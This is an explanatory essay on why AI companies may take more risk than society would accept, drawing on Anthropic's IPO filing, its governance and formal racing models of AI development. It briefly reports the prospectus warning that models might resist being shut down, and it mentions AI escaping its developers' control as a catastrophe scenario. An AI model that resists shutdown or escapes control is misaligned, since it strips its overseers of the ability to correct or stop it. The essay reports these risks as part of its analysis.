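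Even when investors are far-sighted, a company's share price does not reflect harm to outsiders. Suppose investors know that a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $200 trillion. Shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so the danger lowers its value by at most $10 billion, while the expected loss to the world is $2 trillion. If the company spent $20 billion to remove the danger, its share price would fall, even though the precaution would be worth a hundred times its cost.

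## Why might an AI company take more risk than society would accept?

AI companies commit enormous sums years before they can hope to earn them back, which suggests that their investors look beyond the next quarter. By October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share sale, it had promised to buy roughly $500 billion of chips and data centre capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Some of the contracts run for ten years. The total depends on which agreements one counts, and the newsletter thezvi puts it at about $800 billion.

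Long contracts can still create pressure in the short run. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one of Anthropic's contracts, with SpaceX's AI business, costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Anthropic's total revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the third quarter. Its customers mostly pay for what they use, and many can stop at any time, but most of its computing bills are fixed. Anthropic therefore warned investors that slower growth could push it towards default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If it delayed a new model by six months, it would owe $18.6 billion over that period on the SpaceX contract alone, although it could keep selling its older models.

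So a company can plan ten years ahead and still be in a hurry. Impatience cannot explain why it would accept a danger that its own staff describe as catastrophic. The more important reasons are that most of the harm would fall on other people, that the company's own losses are capped, and that money tends to go to whichever company is ahead.

### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only their shares when a company goes bankrupt, so its victims bear whatever damage it cannot pay for. In 1986 Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, called this the judgment-proof problem. The threat of a court judgment does not deter someone who could never pay it.

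Suppose a $3 billion safeguard would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth $20 billion to society, but a company that cares only about its shareholders compares the $3 billion with what they stand to lose:

| Company's value | Shareholders' expected loss | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | Yes |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | No |
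| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | No |

By this reasoning, success should make a company more careful, because it has more to lose. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in September 2023 and roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, November 19, 2026. But any company would lose less in a worldwide catastrophe than the world would, so it has less incentive to avoid one.

Limited liability also distorts decisions about when to release a model. Suppose an early release raises the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 percent, unless it causes a disaster that wipes out the company and does $200 trillion of damage to everyone else. If p is the chance of disaster, shareholders gain on average when

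0.1 × (1 − p) > 1 × p,

which holds for any chance below about 1 in 11. If the calculation includes everyone else's losses, the right-hand side becomes 201 × p, and the early release makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 2,000. Customers gain from an early release too. If they gain ten times as much as the shareholders, the limit rises to about 1 in 180, which is still far stricter than 1 in 11.

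The risk of extinction hardly affects an AI company's share price. As thezvi points out, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds perform identically, so an investor choosing between them can ignore the possibility.

Executives and investors also have reasons for caution besides liability. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the company's executives too. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies would lose heavily if an AI company among them wrecked the economy, so it might want more caution than that company's managers do.

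Anthropic made much the same argument about itself in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account of its governance. The company wrote that the greater the effects on outsiders, the less it expects ordinary corporate governance to serve them. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. Insurance is unlikely to make up for this. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

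### Money follows the leader

Training frontier models takes more capital than most companies could raise, and investors prefer to back a likely winner. If a careful company holds back, its chip suppliers can sell to a less careful one and its researchers can move there. Companies willing to give up profit for safety would then fall behind, leaving frontier models to be built by companies that put profit first.

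Anthropic's third quarter suggests that AI companies have little slack. Users disliked several of its models, OpenAI had a strong new one, and thezvi treats the quarter as a rough patch even though Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in three months. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that any company at the frontier has to keep releasing them, with one release overlapping the next.

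Anthropic could pay its bills through a long delay. At the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It is less clear whether its customers and staff would stay, because that depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from July 2026, quotes the company's statement that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

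In February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version of the policy that dropped the commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. The episode is also poor evidence of short-sightedness, because a company planning fifty years ahead could have made the same argument about its rivals.

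Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. It also warned that its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's.

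These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Companies have a legal reason to mention every danger, because investors who lose money can sue over hidden risks. In the draft, Anthropic also left out how much it spends on safety research and described the returns on that research as uncertain. Earlier that September, the company had disclosed that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July, Wang and Soni report. After reading the full filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and that it would not slow down on its own.

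### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that this status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not let the public hold them to account. The company therefore added two unusual kinds of share.

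Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many shares the company sells. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their control ends about three years after the number of them still at the company falls below three.

A second special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. News reports usually say that the trust chooses four of the seven directors, which is a majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives a more complicated breakdown:

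| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust |
| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority of votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates someone, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

The founders will probably control that committee, so they could block the person who gives the trust its majority. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, already sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. This exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee and help limit that power.

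According to Anthropic's 2023 account, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who helped to design the trust, adds that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

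In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through a separate class of shares, mostly in proportion to how much of their stock they have pledged to charity.

Anthropic's structure protects the company from impatient investors much better than it protects the public from the founders. This may be enough if the founders are as careful as they say. Each of the seven founders owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge reduces each founder's personal gain to about $4 billion, but it may do less to reduce their interest in the share price, since someone with causes to fund also wants more money.

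Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, itself. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so. It is also unclear whether a decision to release a dangerous model would reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring this. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

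### OpenAI and companies with one founder in charge

OpenAI's overseers have more direct power. Since October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of it and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. That authority is in a written agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI could not quietly drop it the way Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy.

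Many of the OpenAI foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, however, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI has tried to keep some overseers separate from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

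OpenAI's history shows why a board's formal powers may not be enough. Its board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the case does not show that investors overrode a safety decision. But a board that could not sustain an ordinary dismissal would have found it at least as hard to halt a lucrative product.

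Control of SpaceX is concentrated in Elon Musk, while seven people share control of Anthropic, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes. Insulating founders from shareholders does not always make a company safer, because some shareholders can want more caution than management does. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings.

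### A call to slow down, and a delay

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay that called for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, as did Elon Musk. Technology shares fell. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay.

Critics could call that hypocrisy, but a company might also act this way if it would gladly slow down under a common rule but expected to lose by slowing down alone. The release is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

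Anthropic did then slow down a little voluntarily. On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay went further than thezvi's reading of the prospectus had suggested. But in a response to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because smaller-scale research was continuing. Anthropic's leaders could also reverse the delay as they liked, whereas the old scaling policy was supposed to oblige the company to stop.

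Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, before the announcement. By December 4 they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Neither the September fall nor the December price is good evidence of whether markets punish caution. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading in September, and the fall in other companies' shares has at least two plausible explanations. Investors may have expected new rules to reduce profits, in which case the fall was a cost of caution. Or they may have been reacting to the danger itself, alarmed to hear the heads of the leading companies agree that the technology was moving too fast. In December, bad news about OpenAI's growth alone could have lifted a competitor's price.

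The delay's effect on Anthropic's share price would be hard to see in any case. If it pushed back every future payment to shareholders by six weeks, and investors wanted a 10 percent return, the company would lose about 1 percent of its value. A newly listed company's share price can easily move by more than that on a day with no news. To measure how investors respond to caution, researchers would need to study many such announcements and compare each company's share price with the rest of the market.

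### Does safety pay for itself?

Amodei answers that safety helps sales. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises an interview in which he argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that the same qualities help to avoid disaster. He also describes a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often take more interest in the practice afterwards. thezvi likes the tactic but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care.

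Tsoy (2026) examines the argument mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Tsoy assumes that one provider sells access to an AI model and that several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots, build products on it. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation, and more safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to sell.

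Competition makes the agencies do more safety training than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers, but part of what it gains is simply what its competitors lose. If there are m agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1, an agency's reward for cutting its costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ).

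With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, each agency aims for roughly 50 percent more training than would be best for the agencies as a group. Customers also benefit when agencies' costs fall, so this is not necessarily too much training for them. In this example, it is about 3 percent less than would be best for agencies and customers combined, but with ten agencies it would be more than that amount.

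The provider, by contrast, may do too little training. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they never do because each bargains separately.

Frontier AI companies are mostly in the provider's position, so the less encouraging result applies to them. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents hurt the firms whose products cause them. That harm is why the agencies are careful. If an accident mainly harmed strangers and also bankrupted the agency, much of its extra caution would disappear. Customers probably do favor safer products when they can notice the difference, as they can with a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't tell from using a model whether it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster.

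### Are the leaders protecting themselves?

Some critics think calls for pacing are a way to hold back competitors. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's November proposals for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can pay for audits more easily than small ones. A mandatory wait before each stronger model would also tend to keep today's leaders ahead.

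The suspicion is reasonable, but a company's support for a common rule does little to confirm it. In the worked example at the start, a company's loss from delay fell from 10 units to 2 when the rule applied to everyone. Such a rule would appeal both to a company that was sincerely worried about the risk and to one that only wanted to make its own business easier.

The company's specific policy requests are more revealing. In the November essay, which thezvi quotes at length, Amodei wrote that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to avoid regulation and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite on both points. He also wrote that no one should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution".

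Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

A company's self-interest can also lead it to favour effective rules. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It therefore has a commercial reason to want its competitors to be careful.

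## How much of the speed comes from competition rather than impatience?

Leaders of rival AI companies have said they would rather slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to get.

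If they meant it, competition is making their companies go faster than they would like. But companies also discount the future and bear only part of the harm they might cause, and both encourage haste. Economists have tried to separate these causes with mathematical models. In the most detailed model, competition explains most of the speed if full-speed development would probably end in catastrophe, and none of it if the risk of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

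### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

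A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to the team.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other hand, there was already a 1-in-n chance that it would win, where n is the number of teams, and that win is now more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

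s = μ / (e × n).

Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

More surprisingly, the danger grows when teams know more about one another. These are the chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
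| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety until the rival no longer thinks overtaking is worth the risk. A leader who is far ahead can be careful, but close races are common enough to lower average safety.

Both results have exceptions. If teams don't much mind losing and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then gamble, and they rarely win against many others.

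Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, took a more favorable view of openness. In their model, public information is less risky overall than private information, unless a tiny lead is nearly enough to win. With public information, rivals who learn that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while those who learn that they are close cut it drastically.

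Nothing in Armstrong and colleagues' model happens over time, so it has no place for impatience.

### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both impatience and competition. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Using more shortens the period but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at one company destroys the value of every company.

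Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk month by month, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H, so a V of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01. Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research produced no new knowledge, V would be negative, because a slower company would spend longer with dangerous systems.

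Under a common rule, every company finishes a month later and nobody loses its place. The only loss is that profits arrive later. If r is the monthly discount rate, the companies as a group accept the delay when

V ≥ r.

A racing company makes a different calculation. With N similar companies, its own research creates only 1/N of the danger, so by waiting it removes only V/N. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, which is commercial leadership. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much an early finish matters. At κ = 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, a company level with its rivals loses κ(N − 1)π/N of its own value by waiting a month. It therefore waits when

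V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition in Gan's paper:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three companies, a 3 percent yearly discount rate and a prize worth half the industry's value, the right-hand side has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Harm to others | 2 × r | 0.50 |
| Contest | 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 | 7.5 |
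| Total | | about 8.3 |

A company racing its competitors waits another month only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the industry would require to wait under a common rule.

"Harm to others" here means harm to the other two companies. Gan leaves out the public's losses, so even the common rule maximises only the companies' joint value. A rule that also counted everyone else's lives would presumably be stricter.

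### Removing one cause at a time

Gan then calculates what happens without the contest, and what happens if each company counts all the harm its own research might do to the others:

| Scenario | Delay must remove, per month | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies count all the harm, but still compete | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
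| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. But if companies first start counting all the harm, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65 percent.

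There is no single correct answer to how much of the gap is due to competition, because the two causes multiply each other and the result depends on which is considered first. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger, and the prize is by far the largest of those benefits.

The common rule in the table would let companies spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capabilities. The period ends within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it about 2,900-fold in 69 months. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best version would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

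Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also helps less than one might expect, because companies would feel able to race faster. If every company spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

### A more impatient manager

A discount rate of 3 percent a year is low for a business. Suppose instead that a manager discounts at 20 percent a year, or about 1.67 percent a month, and the contest part stays the same. This example is not in Gan's paper. The table also includes a manager who does not discount at all.

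| Yearly discount rate | Discounting | Harm to others | Contest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | about 8.3 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 3.33 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Even for the impatient manager, competition accounts for 60 percent of the total. The second column is zero when the discount rate r is zero, because it is r counted two more times. It measures how much companies overstate the benefit of early profits when they ignore the harm to the other companies.

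Impatience hardly changes the speed of the race. Gan's results for other cases imply that companies with a discount rate of 12.5 percent would spend as much as they could on capabilities and finish in 14.6 months instead of 18, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Perfectly patient companies would take 18 to 22 months, and the chance of catastrophe would still be at least 66 percent.

Patience matters more under a common rule than in a race. If the whole industry discounted at 20 percent under such a rule, it would require each month of delay to remove 1.67 percent instead of 0.25 percent. Based on the scenarios above, the chance of catastrophe would then be somewhere between 12 and 33 percent, compared with 6 percent for a patient industry. In this model, reforms that make executives think further ahead would therefore achieve little by themselves, but could make a common rule considerably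 stricter.

### Where the numbers come from

All of this depends on inputs that Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured κ. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capabilities and calculated that V is 8.3 percent a month at that speed. Gan then subtracted the 0.75 percent that discounting and harm to others can explain, and chose κ so that competition accounted for the rest.

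The share of speed attributed to competition is therefore what remains after subtracting the effect of impatience, and it could include anything else that makes companies hurry. Anthropic's fixed computing bills could be one such factor. Doubt about the danger could be another, since an executive who thinks the risk is tiny can move fast even without a rival.

If full-speed development carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, V at the assumed speed is just 1.7 percent a month, so the contest can account for much less. Removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap and removing it second closes 20 percent, for an average of 44 percent. The contest part of the condition is only about 1 percent a month. For the manager who discounts at 20 percent, discounting and harm to others would add up to 5 percent a month, five times as much as the contest.

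If the risk is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and harm to others are enough to make companies go at least as fast as Gan assumed, so competition isn't needed to explain their speed. AI researchers' median estimates are below that limit, though Gan points out that the risk from a full-speed race should be higher than the risk from AI in general. Someone who thinks AI is only moderately dangerous could accept the algebra and still conclude that competition is a minor cause.

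The calculation also fails if progress is very fast. When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies choose to use half their computing power for capabilities. If κ stays at 0.075, they use as much as they can for capabilities.

### When one company slows down alone

Anthropic's six-week delay raised the question of what one company can achieve while its rivals carry on. In Gan's model one company limits its spending on capabilities and the other two respond as they like:

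| Share the careful company spends | Share each rival spends | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each row, the limit achieves 27 to 30 percent as much when only the careful company adopts it as it would as a common rule. In the last row, the company has almost stopped, and most of the improvement comes from its own withdrawal. If its rivals had not reacted at all, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent.

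When one of three companies shows a little restraint, the other two slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. Gan's main case is exactly at that threshold, so rivals respond only to large restraint.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, explains that if one company convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off.

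The commitment has to be convincing, which is difficult. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than three years after making it, and a rival that expected this would have had no reason to slow down. Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three companies to follow the common rule would fail, since each would gain by breaking it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of competitors, the danger is so great that companies are worse off on average if they build the technology than if none of them ever does, yet they may keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain how an executive can sincerely call AI a threat to humanity and still spend billions building it.

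### Is it worse to have more competitors?

In Gan's model, more companies make the race faster. Each one counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from:

| Companies | Delay must remove, per month | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are calculated with the industry's total danger at any given speed staying the same however many companies there are, so adding a fourth company reduces each of the others' share of it. Gan also tried keeping the danger from each company fixed instead. Companies then don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one company to five.

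Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. If a fixed pool of money and talent is split among more companies, each spends a larger share of what it has on speed. Giving every company more resources can lower the risk in a small industry, because companies use some of the money for safety, but it raises the risk in a crowded one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that a supplier with enough market power over computing chips can also affect how careful its customers are.

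*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, gives nearly the opposite answer. In its model, each company decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more useful and so more likely to win, but past some unknown limit it destroys everyone. The danger is greatest with two companies, provided that winning matters less to them than surviving.

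The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly depends on (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of companies. This value falls from 0.25 for two companies to 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement seldom changes who wins when many companies are competing.

The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about the danger. Gan adds up the danger from each company, so a company can regard its own contribution as a small part of the total. In Polborn's model, only the loosest restrictions matter, so a company that loosens its own beyond everyone else's is responsible for the whole increase in risk. Gan's model fits accidents that could happen separately at each company, while Polborn's fits a technology that becomes uncontrollable at a certain level, whichever company reaches it first. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so the models don't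 show whether a merger between two of five AI companies would make the world safer. In both, however, a single developer would be more careful than two.

Polborn also finds that the most reckless company determines how dangerous the industry becomes. Once one company loosens its restrictions, the others are no safer for keeping theirs, so they match it. If a small advantage is decisive enough, every company drops all its restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the loss.

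### Companies that react to each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed at the start and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, but capabilities can improve faster. There is no risk of disaster while capabilities stay at or below the level that safety research can handle. Once the leading company exceeds that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment. Pacing here means advancing capabilities exactly as fast as safety improves.

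Suppose safety improves half as fast as the companies can, and the yearly risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of it. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit by 20 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Fudenberg and Koh's:

| Yearly risk of disaster | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | Race |
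| Between 4% and 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pace |

Each company's profit grows by 8 percent a year if both race and by 4 percent if both pace. If the risk is smaller than that difference of 4 percentage points a year, both companies prefer racing even to an unbreakable agreement to pace.

The upper limit comes from the case of a company slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. While it leads, the company alone decides whether capabilities go beyond what is safe. By slowing to half speed, it gives up 10 points of growth, half of the 20 percent that its own progress brings. If the risk is higher than 10 percent, it still slows down until the rival catches up, so the racing cannot be permanent.

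Between the two limits, both companies would be better off if they both paced, but neither wants to slow down if its rival will keep racing. This is an assurance game, and it matches what Hassabis and Amodei said they wanted. A credible promise might be enough in this range, whereas below 4 percent companies would need an enforced rule.

In general, if a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed, the lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − g)α. Faster safety research lowers both limits because companies then give up less by keeping pace with it.

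The discount rate appears in neither formula, so impatience doesn't affect which outcomes are possible if the risk is constant. Impatience does matter if the risk grows as capabilities get further ahead. Patient companies care more about the greater danger later in the race, so they are more willing to pace.

The lower limit, a 3 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, is alarmingly high from the public's point of view, but these companies would still race because they compare the risk only with their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that companies that also cared about the public's losses would pace more readily.

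### Hidden capabilities

AI companies usually have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh assume a delay before a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival. A company that has agreed to pace its development can then race in secret. If the delay is a year and safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, the company can build a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot close the gap.

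Suppose the companies in the invented example discount profits at 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 5 percent, they can keep pacing as long as models stay hidden for no more than 2.8 years. At 4.2 percent, just above the lower limit, they can keep pacing only if models stay hidden for less than seven months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when companies are only just willing to cooperate. If the risk is above the upper limit, they can keep pacing however long models stay hidden.

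Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with the kind of inside access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could shorten the delay.

Gan considers complete openness, in which every company publishes all its capability research immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's work would speed up the whole industry equally, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies would publish late or keep some results back, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Gan treats the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, but publishing everything looks much worse if the worry is that someone will use the research to build a weapon.

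### Stopping when the other side may not

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that each decide when to stop for good, rather than how fast to advance. If each sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, competition makes them go further than a monopolist would, but only to the point beyond which neither would want to continue alone if its rival had stopped. Each can safely stop there because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

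If news travels slowly, the company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. With long enough delays, both companies may race until disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years if the rates are yearly, so slow news alone seems unlikely to cause such a race.

Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose each company thinks the other may be irrational and never stop. With little trust, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may race or stop together, and with high trust, rational companies almost always stop.

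Faster news can make companies less likely to stop, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. In the same example, suppose each company sees an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, they can agree to stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. An 8 percent chance is enough only because the example has a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and a smaller danger would require more trust.

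### What the models take for granted

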